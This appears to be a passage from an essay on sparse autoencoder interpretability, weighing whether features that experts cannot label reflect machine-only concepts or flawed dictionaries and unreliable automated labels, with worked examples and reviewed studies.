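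BinProp writes its explanations in ordinary language, so a player can read them and try them out immediately. But it can only find concepts that a language model can put into words. Running it on the puzzles from the grandmaster study would be an interesting test. If its descriptions picked out the same positions as AlphaZero's directions, those concepts could probably have been put into words from the start.

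Researchers have studied Go in similar ways. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used 10,000 annotated games to look for human Go terms inside Go-playing networks. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) tries to help people learn from KataGo, a program that has beaten top players, by breaking its evaluation of a position into the effects of particular groups of stones. Only a small share of the possible groups had much effect, which should make the evaluation easier to explain, but most of the important effects involved many stones at once. A person could read an exact list of these stones and still struggle to remember the pattern or recognise a similar one in another game.

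There is also evidence from professional Go players, who have been able to study superhuman programs since AlphaGo. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), citing a 2023 study by Shin and others, reports that players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. One advantage of this evidence is that it comes from real games rather than a few hours of puzzles.

It is less useful for deciding whether the players learned new concepts, because they can also improve by copying a program's moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites a 2025 study whose title mentions both advancing knowledge and reduced diversity. One would expect less diversity if many players copied the same moves. To tell copying from learning a concept, researchers would have to test players on positions where they could not have memorised the program's answer. The grandmaster study did this, but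 with only four people.

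## Dictionary features that experts cannot label

The grandmasters each had several hours to learn three or four concepts. Researchers who study a language model with a sparse autoencoder get a dictionary of many thousands of features, and they may spend only a minute deciding what a feature responds to. When they cannot tell, the feature might track a concept that people lack, but there are two more ordinary explanations.

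*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "transform" and to a range of things connected with it, even in texts that seem unrelated. The feature is active on the questions "are autobots stronger than decepticons?" (Autobots are robots from the Transformers films), "why crgo core is used?" (manufacturers use CRGO steel in the cores of electrical transformers) and "what is ctrl t in photoshop?" (Ctrl+T is the shortcut for transforming an image). It is also active on a sentence about Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, whose hero wakes up as an insect.

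A researcher who failed to see the connection would have missed a familiar pattern. Another fair explanation is that the dictionary, with only 4,096 entries, is too small. In a dictionary with 131,072 entries, the films, the electrical device and transformations in geometry each have their own feature, so the smaller dictionary seems to have merged them. Some other feature might be puzzling because it represents a machine-only concept. A researcher can't tell which of these three explanations is right from the puzzling texts alone, because the texts would be puzzling in all three cases.

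### Three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a program to help experts find out why automatically written labels go wrong. They tested it with three researchers who had one to three years' experience in interpretability. The features came from a sparse autoencoder for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google. The layer has 3,584 activations, and the dictionary has 16,384 features.

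For each feature, the program had 20 text snippets on which the feature was active. Five came from each quarter of the feature's range of activation strengths, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature seem more consistent than it is. The experts could also read labels written by three language models, along with scores for how well each label picked out the feature's texts.

The experts first checked pairs of features with similar directions for what Kim and colleagues call incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept without a sensible boundary. For the remaining features, they judged whether the labels fitted the examples, and had to give a reason if they did not. They chose "missed syntax" if the labels left out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, "missed context" if the labels left out a shared topic or tone, and "noisy activation" if the examples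 had no coherent pattern.

Nobody could inspect 16,384 features in the two hours or so that each expert spent. The experts gave a final category to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, taking about a minute over each decision. A classifier then extended each expert's decisions to the rest of the dictionary, with these results:

| Expert | Incoherent splitting | Well explained | Missed syntax | Missed context | Noisy activation |
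|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 8,403 | 70 | 731 | 7,123 |
| 2 | 18 | 7,567 | 1,187 | 243 | 7,369 |
| 3 | 42 | 7,319 | 820 | 590 | 7,613 |

Well-explained features made up 45 to 51 per cent of the dictionary, and noisy ones about 43 to 46 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the dictionary rather than from the language models that wrote the labels. By their account, retraining the sparse autoencoder would help with these features, but better labels would not.

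### How far to trust the counts

The experts called only 16, 20 and 25 features noisy by hand, so classifiers produced nearly all of the last column, and the headline figure depends heavily on how well they generalised. Noisy features made up 18 to 24 per cent of each expert's own final decisions, about half their share of the whole dictionary. This difference doesn't show that the classifiers were wrong, because the experts did not label a random sample. The program chose features for them, often ones that were hard for the classifier to label.

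The program also sent features with low label scores to the "needs revision" group before an expert saw them. Its default cutoff divides the features roughly in half. This may partly explain why three people who disagreed about many individual features reached such similar totals.

To check the labels, one author spent about eight hours reviewing the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The author also consulted answers and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, before choosing a category. Kim and colleagues accept that the result reflects the author's interpretation and is not independent ground truth.

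They compared everyone with this reference using a measure called macro-F1. For one category, precision is the share of a method's choices that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the method finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a method labels ten features as noisy, eight of them correctly, and there are 16 noisy features, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

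The experts' hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifiers' labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The program had picked out ambiguous features for the experts, so the reference set has a larger share of hard cases than the whole dictionary, and the classifiers may have done better elsewhere. Kim and colleagues think their labels are good enough to identify the most common type of failure but not to diagnose individual features. Even the first claim needs some caution, because all three experts used the same scores and the same kind of classifier, so their agreement is not fully independent.

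The researchers also tried replacing human judgement with fixed cutoffs on the scores. This version found only 10 per cent of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58 per cent of them as well explained. The individual experts' sessions found 67 to 87 per cent of the noisy features. So a feature can pass an automatic check even when a person who reads the examples sees no pattern. But this check was lenient, since it accepted an average score of 0.35 on measures where random guessing gives 0.5.

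Expert judgements can also be biased. One expert read the machine-written labels before looking at the examples. For one feature, the labels centred on the word "missing". The expert at first found few matches and rejected the labels, but accepted them after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other decisions in a similar way. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The other two experts formed their own guesses first and did not show this pattern.

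The label may have made the expert see a pattern that wasn't there. But an omitted citation is something missing, so the label may equally have helped the expert notice a real pattern. Either way, the decision depended on which concept the expert already had in mind. The experts also differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones, which is where one would expect disagreement if "noisy" partly means that the expert can't see a pattern.

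### Why an unfamiliar pattern would count as noise

A machine-only concept would probably end up in the noisy category. Under DECODE's instructions, a feature is noisy if its examples show no discernible pattern and its labels have little in common. The language models would give a machine-only concept different labels, and the expert would find nothing that connected its examples. The category is meant for features with no coherent pattern, but the experts could test only whether they recognised one.

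The experts had no category for a coherent pattern that people do not recognise, and only "noisy" would fit such a feature. To choose "missed context", an expert has to identify the context that the labels missed. The 7,000 or so noisy features are therefore no evidence against machine-only concepts, though they are little evidence for them either, because a badly built dictionary would produce the same result.

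Kim and colleagues suggest filtering out noisy features, restricting later analysis to well-explained ones, or retraining the sparse autoencoder. These remedies could also remove features that experts cannot label. If researchers keep retraining until most features have good labels, they will tend to choose dictionaries that match the concepts they already have.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their five categories may not cover every failure. They mention features that combine several meanings, as the "transform" feature does, and features that are better understood through their effect on the model's output. For example, a feature that makes the model more likely to write a closing bracket could be active in the middle of a recipe, a legal judgment and a computer program. The snippets would look unrelated to an expert who didn't know what the model was about to write. The expert would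 be familiar with the concept of a closing bracket but lack the evidence needed to connect it to the feature.

Statistical tests can also miss features that a network uses. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, examined the 512 most active features in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as it read sentences from film reviews. For each feature, Enkhbayar made a decoy with similar correlations to the other features but no link of its own to whether the review was positive. A feature passed if it predicted the review's sentiment sufficiently better than its decoy did, and 129 passed. The paper describes the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations. But a feature unrelated to sentiment would fail this test even if the network depended on it, whether it tracked French words or a concept that only machines have.

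### Splitting and absorption

There is plenty of evidence that dictionaries divide up activations in arbitrary ways. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This can be useful, for instance if a feature for music splits into separate features for jazz and opera, but the boundary between the new features can also make no sense.

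One of the experts using DECODE found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". A second feature was active only on "state". The "sta" feature seemed to cover every word with that prefix except "state". Both features had accurate labels, and the expert noticed this exception only by reading their examples side by side.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a related problem that Chanin and others named feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this.

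Suppose a network uses the direction (1, 0) for mathematics and adds (0, 1) when the topic is algebra. A text about geometry then has the activation (1, 0), and a text about algebra has (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs a total strength of 2 to rebuild the algebra text, 1 for each direction. If its second entry has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, that entry can rebuild the text alone with a strength of about 1.41. Training penalizes total strength, so it favors the second dictionary, in which the mathematics feature does not activate on algebra. Someone who had never heard of algebra would see a mathematics feature that fails to activate on some mathematical texts for no apparent reason.

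Splitting and absorption mostly produce familiar concepts with strange exceptions, so they explain odd boundaries better than features with no visible pattern. Merging is a more likely cause of apparent noise. If one feature combines five unrelated topics, 20 examples will include about four on each topic, and a careful reader may notice the groups. If it combines 20 topics, the reader will see about one example of each.

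It is hard to say how common any of these faults is. DECODE's experts classified only 18 to 57 features as incoherent splitting, far fewer than they called noisy. But they caught only 23 to 44 per cent of such features in the reference set, so the real number is probably higher.

Some splitting may also be temporary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of these, starting with the most common. If so, a broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows should eventually return. They looked for this in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In one, the best feature for the initial letter "a" covered fewer of the right cases as the dictionary grew, then more again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared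 when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per text as the largest ones. At least in that case, the splitting seems to have come from the limit on features per text rather than from the network's own concepts.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If a feature reflects something in the network, other dictionaries for the same network should contain it too. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which are determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a single unlabelled feature as a discovery about the network.

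*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) also reviews work that softens this conclusion. Lan and others found that the overall spaces the features span remain similar, even between language models. Gerasimov and others reported in 2026 that features which change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they fall into groups whose combined space recurs across seeds. This suggests that the dictionaries cover the same subspaces but use different axes to describe them.

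Two dictionaries can describe the same plane exactly using different directions. If one uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the activation (3, 4) has coordinates of 3 and 4 in the first and 5 and 0 in the second. If the network placed the days of the week on a circle in this plane, the first dictionary might have a feature that was strongest for Monday, and the second a feature that was strongest between two other days. The circle would appear in both dictionaries, even though these features would not. A researcher who can't make sense of one such feature may need to study the features that describe the plane together.

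Ghosh and colleagues studied another source of disagreement, the amount of training data. They trained dictionaries on activations from 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. They paired up the features and counted a pair as the same feature only if the two directions were within about 45 degrees of each other in both the encoder and the decoder.

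For one common type of sparse autoencoder, 2 per cent of the features met this standard at 5 million tokens, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. By then the reconstructions were already nearly as good as those of the full dictionary, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the individual features are the right ones. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will come to agree under certain conditions, one of which is that a single best set of features exists. If several sets are equally good, more data will not necessarily make the dictionaries agree.

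Even a feature's closest counterpart in another dictionary can have a quite different label. In one pair, the feature trained on less data responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while the other responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a more closely aligned pair, both features responded to comparative words, such as those before "than".

The choice of training data also affects how many features people can label. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as different from one another as possible, automatic label scores were higher than with random selection in 79 per cent of comparisons, although reconstruction was usually worse. Because the network was the same in both cases, a high share of unlabelled features may reflect how the dictionary was trained more than the concepts in the network.

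Other evidence suggests that many features are stable. In the tests of the atomic theory, about 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap never exceeded 15 per cent. The researchers varied the dictionary size and the data rather than the seed alone, so their results do not directly contradict Paulo and Belrose.

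More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, which makes rare concepts harder to find. If a network uses a strange concept in one text out of a million, most dictionaries may be too small to include it, and a feature that tracks it may look like an accident of one training run. Finding a feature in several dictionaries is good evidence that it reflects something in the network, but failing to find it again is weaker evidence against this.

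### Features that miss similar texts

A label that fits every text on which a feature is active may still be too broad. If a feature is active on 20 sentences about watermelons, one might call it the watermelon feature, but the examples don't show how many other sentences about watermelons it is inactive on. Tian and colleagues call the share of similar texts that activate a feature its sensitivity.

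They measured sensitivity without using labels. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 snippets that activated the feature and asked it to write ten new ones of the same kind. If seven of the ten activated the feature, its sensitivity was 0.7. They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model in the same family as the one in DECODE. Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 by a fifth or fewer.

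The language model might have written poor imitations, so the researchers had people rate some of the texts without knowing their source. The raters judged that 79 per cent of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from that feature's examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated it.

Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the features are poor, and absorption could explain it. But the ratings would look the same if the features tracked a real distinction that the raters could not see. A machine-only concept would look roughly like a feature that reliably separates texts people cannot tell apart.

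Researchers could check whether the model treats the two sets of texts differently later in its computation. If it continues both sets of watermelon sentences in the same way, the boundary probably comes from the dictionary. If the continuations differ in a consistent way, and changing the feature removes that difference, the boundary is more likely to reflect a distinction the model uses.

The effect of dictionary size points towards the more mundane explanation in most cases. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. All these dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, so the network's concepts can't have changed between them, and at least part of the decline must come from the dictionaries.

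However, we can learn little from these results about features that nobody can label. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79 per cent of features from the largest dictionaries. For the human ratings, they used only features with good label scores. Doing otherwise would be hard, because a language model can't easily write more texts of the same kind if it can't identify the kind.

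### What dictionaries leave out

A network might also use a concept that no dictionary feature tracks. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues note that a reconstruction built from dictionary features contains less information than the original activation. They suggest that this helps explain why Kantamneni and others found that classifiers using dictionary features did no better than classifiers using the activations directly. Those classifiers were trained to detect 113 familiar properties, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

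If a dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and keeps only the largest strength, it rebuilds the activation (3, 4) as (0, 4). The analysis then leaves out the remainder, (3, 0). If the network uses the 3 for something, nobody will discover that by reading the examples for the second direction.

Researchers often measure such losses by putting the reconstruction back into the language model and checking how much worse the model predicts the next word. They compare the result with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros, which is a very low baseline. If the model's error is normally 2, but 12 with zeros and 2.1 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers 99 per cent of the difference. The last 1 per cent could come from slightly worse predictions on all texts or from complete failure on a few unusual ones.

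Counting unlabelled features can't provide even a rough limit on the size of M − H. The count includes badly cut features that track no concept, and it leaves out machine-only concepts that the dictionary failed to capture or that have a plausible but wrong label.

### Unanticipated concepts that people can name

The case for using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts is strong, but it mostly concerns concepts that people already have. By 2025, sparse autoencoders had done badly in several evaluations. Besides the work on detection, Wu and others had found that asking a language model to mention a topic worked better than steering it with a dictionary feature. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

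Peng and colleagues reply that in these tests the researcher names the concept at the start, so there is nothing to discover. Their examples of discovery include a study by Lindsey and others of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". Further interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. The same researchers found that when a model adds 36 and 59, it uses one feature for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a final digit of 5, which together lead to 95.

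Few people would have predicted those features, but anyone can understand them once they have a label. They are unconceived alternatives in Stanford's sense, made up of concepts that researchers already had. A method that reveals such explanations is very useful and may well correct many wrong hypotheses about networks, but this does not show that it will also reveal concepts outside H.

Movva and others trained a sparse autoencoder on a collection of headlines and selected the features that predicted how much attention each headline received. They then had a language model label those features. A researcher can test the resulting hypothesis by marking which headlines fit a label, without using the features again, so a faulty feature will not produce a false conclusion. But a feature can't be tested this way if it represents a concept so unfamiliar that nobody can label it.

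Researchers could compare how well a feature and its label predict an outcome. If a feature predicts 12 per cent of the variation in clicks, but marking the headlines by its label predicts only 5 per cent, the label leaves out something that helps predict clicks. A better label might capture it. If many people tried to write one and none succeeded, the feature would deserve a closer look.

Protein models may be a better place to try this than headlines. Adams and others, cited by Peng and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders on a model of protein sequences and found features that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. Like AlphaZero, a protein model learns from something other than human writing, so there is less reason to expect that people have already drawn all its useful distinctions.

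### Observations that would separate the explanations

Even if researchers can only designate a feature, three kinds of experiment on it would be especially informative:

| If the feature... | Other dictionaries and similar models | Changing the feature | People who study examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| results from a badly cut dictionary | usually lack it, though its group may recur | has weak or mixed effects | cannot predict it, or predict it too broadly |
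| tracks a familiar pattern that the labeller missed | usually contain it | has a specific effect | learn it quickly and can then name it |
| tracks a machine-only concept that people can learn | usually contain it | has a specific effect | learn it with practice but struggle to put it into words |
| tracks an untranslatable concept | usually contain it | has a specific effect | do not learn to predict it |

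The first two experiments can show that a feature is probably not an accident of one dictionary, especially if researchers repeat the analysis on a network with random weights as a control. They cannot distinguish a familiar pattern from an unfamiliar one, because a feature for closing brackets would pass both as easily as a feature for a machine-only concept. To tell the two apart, people have to try to learn the feature.

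In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a model's concepts if they can predict from the input when the concepts will be active, and predict the model's output from those activations. This standard is useful for features that experts cannot label, because people can make both predictions without naming the concept.

Researchers could run a simple version of the test by showing people examples with feedback, then asking them to sort 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature. Someone guessing would get 60 or more right about 3 per cent of the time. If researchers tried this on 50 features with one person each, one or two would probably seem learnable by luck, so the researchers would need to retest the successes on fresh texts.

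The texts that do not activate the feature have to be well chosen. If all the active texts are legal documents and the others are recipes, people can sort them by topic alone. Tian and colleagues' method can supply harder comparisons because it produces texts that people judge indistinguishable from the real examples but that do not activate the feature. Their raters gave a single opinion and received no feedback. If raters who received feedback learned to separate the two sets, the feature would be tracking a distinction they could not see before. If they did not learn, the boundary might be arbitrary, or they might need more practice.

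One of DECODE's experts wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature became active, instead of relying on fixed examples. A learner could then test a guess by changing one word at a time. This would also help with familiar patterns that a list of snippets hides. For example, someone who suspected that the "sta" feature had an exception could type "state" to check.

People's failure to learn to predict a feature would be evidence of an untranslatable concept only if the feature had passed the other experiments. Without those results, a badly constructed dictionary would explain the failure at least as well, because people can't learn to predict a feature that has no pattern. Even if the feature recurred and had specific effects, the learners might have had too little time, as may have happened with some of the grandmasters.

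The features that DECODE's experts marked by hand as noisy would be a sensible place to start. There are at most 61, and anyone can look up the dictionary on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features. Kim and colleagues did not test whether any of these features recurs in another dictionary or has a specific effect on what Gemma writes.

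## How automated labelling treats an unfamiliar feature

Nobody reads the examples for most dictionary features because there are too many features. A language model usually writes the labels in public directories such as Neuronpedia. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined some of these labels in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. One feature, from a dictionary for a late layer of Meta's Llama 3.1, is labelled "references to coffee" but is active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". The researchers suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The modified model used words such as "casket" where the unmodified model had written about a coffin.

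Anyone who sees the two words together can guess that the feature responds to the letters "coff". The labelling model missed this familiar pattern, but one more example is enough to correct the label. If the feature had tracked something unfamiliar, the same procedure would probably have produced a familiar label anyway, and one more example might not have corrected it.

### Writing and scoring a label

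A labelling program first runs a large collection of text through the network and records where each feature is active. It then shows a language model, called the explainer, some of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and asks for a short description. Another language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. Poché and colleagues, whose software library includes this process, describe the aim as giving each feature a "human-meaningful" label.

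Bills and others at OpenAI introduced this kind of scoring, called simulation, in 2023 for single neurons. Their scorer predicted the neuron's activation on every word, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Suppose a feature's activations on four words are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0. The label has missed one of the two active words, but the correlation is still 0.97 because it depends mostly on the strongest activations.

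Simulation takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two scores that take less, and both have become common. For detection, the scorer reads the label and judges which texts activate the feature. For fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with certain words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the label. In one example from the paper's instructions, the label is about the tight end position in American football, so a text with "tight end" marked is correct, while one with "about" and "men" marked is not.

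Consider how the detection score would treat the feature that Pierucci and colleagues imagined, which is active on deceptive promises in dialogue, deceptive cadences in music, exceptions that change how a legal rule reads, and late branches that change a program's result. Suppose that 60 of 100 activating texts are dialogues, simply because the collection contains a lot of fiction, and that the explainer writes "deceptive promises in conversation". The scorer judges that this label fits the 60 dialogues, none of the other 40 activating texts, and 5 of 100 texts on which the feature is inactive. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

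(0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775

Guessing would give a detection score of 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found average scores between 0.655 and 0.688 for features of Pythia-160M, a small language model. A score of 0.775 would therefore look quite good, even though the label leaves 40 per cent of the activating texts unexplained. Those are the texts that would have shown a reader that the feature wasn't really about promises.

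The balanced score also does not reflect how poorly the label works in ordinary text, where the feature is rare. If the feature is active on one text in 1,000, then a million texts include 1,000 that activate it, and the label fits 600 of them. It also fits 5 per cent of the other 999,000, or 49,950. So only about 1.2 per cent of the texts that fit the label activate the feature.

### Where the familiar label comes from

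The choice of examples matters most when a feature responds to several kinds of text with different strengths. If the imagined feature is strongest on dialogues, the explainer may receive only dialogues. Van der Ben and colleagues' detection test also uses the most strongly activating texts, which the scorer has to distinguish from random inactive ones. If all the active texts were dialogues, the label could fit every one of them and score (1.00 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975 without being tested on the feature's musical and legal examples.

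Scoring is also easy when the inactive texts are chosen at random. A feature for deceptive promises should be inactive on sincere ones, but a random sample might not contain any promises. The label "promises in conversation" could then score as well as one that mentions the deception.

Ronge and colleagues give several examples of labels that fit only some of a feature's activity. One label mentions "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but the feature is also active for exposure in photography. Another mentions Morocco, but the feature also responds to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand and do not claim they are typical. They also point out that the fault could lie in the label or in the feature, which may combine several concepts.

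The explainer is another source of familiar labels, because a language model that has learned from human writing can easily find a topic in almost any set of texts. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The feature is mostly active on whatever follows phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and isn't active on the word "coffee" alone. The explainer seems to have named the usual topic of the texts and missed the role of the preceding phrase.

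In a more extreme case, a feature labelled as referring to climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of the words and word pieces in the text. The explainer, whose task was to produce a description, gave this label even though it is almost useless for predicting when the feature will be active.

A similar label from a second language model adds little support for the first, because both models have learned from much the same human writing. That shared training might lead both to describe the dialogues as containing deceptive promises.

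Requiring the label to be a short phrase then removes detail. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) write that labels are often broad summaries of the texts. They cite *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) for the finding that labels are superficial and oversimplified. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1. Three of these features had identical labels but behaved differently.

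They also tested whether the labels distinguished five coffee features in one layer. For each feature, they chose ten terms that suited its label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés and coffee culture, and measured how active all five features were on them. Only two of the five sets of terms activated the feature with the matching label more than the other four. If a network drew distinctions among texts about coffee that people do not draw, a directory would probably show several features with nearly interchangeable labels. It would also show this if the sparse autoencoder had split one coffee feature arbitrarily.

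Finally, the scorer shares the explainer's language and is often the same model. If somebody labelled the imagined feature with an invented word, the label might be perfectly accurate, but a scorer that didn't know the word would have to guess, and the label would score about 0.5. "Deceptive promises in conversation" would score much higher. Label scores therefore measure how well a language model can predict a feature from words it already understands, and choosing the highest-scoring label favours a rough description in familiar terms over an exact but unfamiliar one.

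### The same sentence in another alphabet

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labels still hold when the same content appears in another form. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne used 300 English sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. A language model reworded them, and native speakers checked and corrected the reworded versions.

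The features came from dictionaries for Google's Gemma-3-27B. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, since these presumably respond to the meaning. Their labels also had to describe content, as in "diseases and conditions". One would expect such a feature to be active on the same sentence in any language. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it was inactive:

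| Layer (of 62) | Reworded English | Russian | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In layer 53, the features missed about one in 14 of the reworded English sentences and about one in three of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions contain the same words, so the difference between them must come from the alphabet. Karne suggests that the features respond most reliably to the kinds of writing most common in the model's training. English is the main language of 40 to 45 per cent of web pages, Russian of 6 to 7 per cent, and Serbian of less than 0.3 per cent.

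Selection accounts for part of the gap between languages, as Karne acknowledges, because features had to respond to English and Russian to be included, but not to Serbian. Selection can't explain the difference between the two alphabets. Karne also looked only at the last position in each sentence, so some of the missing features may have been active earlier. When a feature is missing, a more general one may have taken over its role.

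Someone who uses a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model might not notice that it works poorly in Serbian, because nothing in the label suggests this. Labels from two explainers gave nearly the same results, so a better explainer would probably not have solved the problem on its own.

It is less clear what these results imply about the network's concepts. One could say that the network has the concept of disease but often fails to recognise it in Cyrillic, or that it has a narrower concept, something like disease as people write about it in common languages. This is Davidson's problem of separating beliefs from concepts, and the miss rates don't settle it. On either account, the exception is easy to state in familiar terms, and Karne knew to try another alphabet. An unfamiliar feature would also have exceptions to its label, but researchers would have no idea which property of the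 text to vary to find them.

### Scores that depend on the sample

Van der Ben and colleagues give reasons to doubt that label scores are reliable enough for researchers to use low scores to find features that existing words don't describe well. They scored roughly 100 to 270 features at a time from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, changing only one part of the procedure in each comparison. They varied the collection of texts, the random selection of examples from it, the explainer, and the wording of the label.

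They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance is 0.01 between features and 0.03 between repeated scores for the same feature, the result is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor.

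When Van der Ben and colleagues changed only which random examples they drew from the same collection, the reliability of detection scores was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. For simulation scores, it was slightly below zero for both models. Fuzzing scores were a little more reliable, at 0.35 and 0.16, but they were the only ones that were also unreliable when the researchers reworded the label, at 0.24 and 0.27. Detection scores hardly changed with rewording, with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93. The researchers consider detection the most stable score overall.

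The averages were much steadier than the scores of individual features, which explains how the problem could go unnoticed. Different random draws also produced very different lists of the ten best-labelled features. For simulation and detection, these lists overlapped about as little as two lists of ten picked at random from 250 features, which would share 0.4 features on average. The wording of the labels stayed similar even when the scores changed, so comparing labels did not reveal the instability.

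The researchers looked at the top of the ranking, but someone searching for unfamiliar features would start at the bottom. The reliability figures cover all the features the researchers scored, so the bottom of the ranking is probably unstable too. A feature may score 0.52 on one draw because of an unlucky set of examples, then 0.75 on the next.

The researchers did not vary the scorer and studied only one layer of each model, so other combinations of scorer and layer might be more reliable. They recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and trusting the scores only if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top lists overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Running the same check on the lowest scores would make sense for unfamiliar features.

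### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on such networks and labelled the features as usual.

They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained tables that convert words into activations and activations back into words. As another control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word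 appeared.

A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each dictionary, and the same model scored them by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The scores separated trained from random versions better in small models, as Bricken and others had found earlier for single-layer models.

A random network can produce easily labelled features because it still receives meaningful text. The word "coffee" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the network's random weights turn it into another list that varies only with the surrounding words. A sparse autoencoder can learn to detect that second list. The label "the word coffee" would then be accurate and score well, even though the network has done nothing useful with the word.

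Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one word and 3 bits if it falls equally on eight. In the trained models, it rose in later layers. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise, so most of their features seem to have responded to one or a few words. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features could not follow any word, so a wide spread does not by itself show abstraction.

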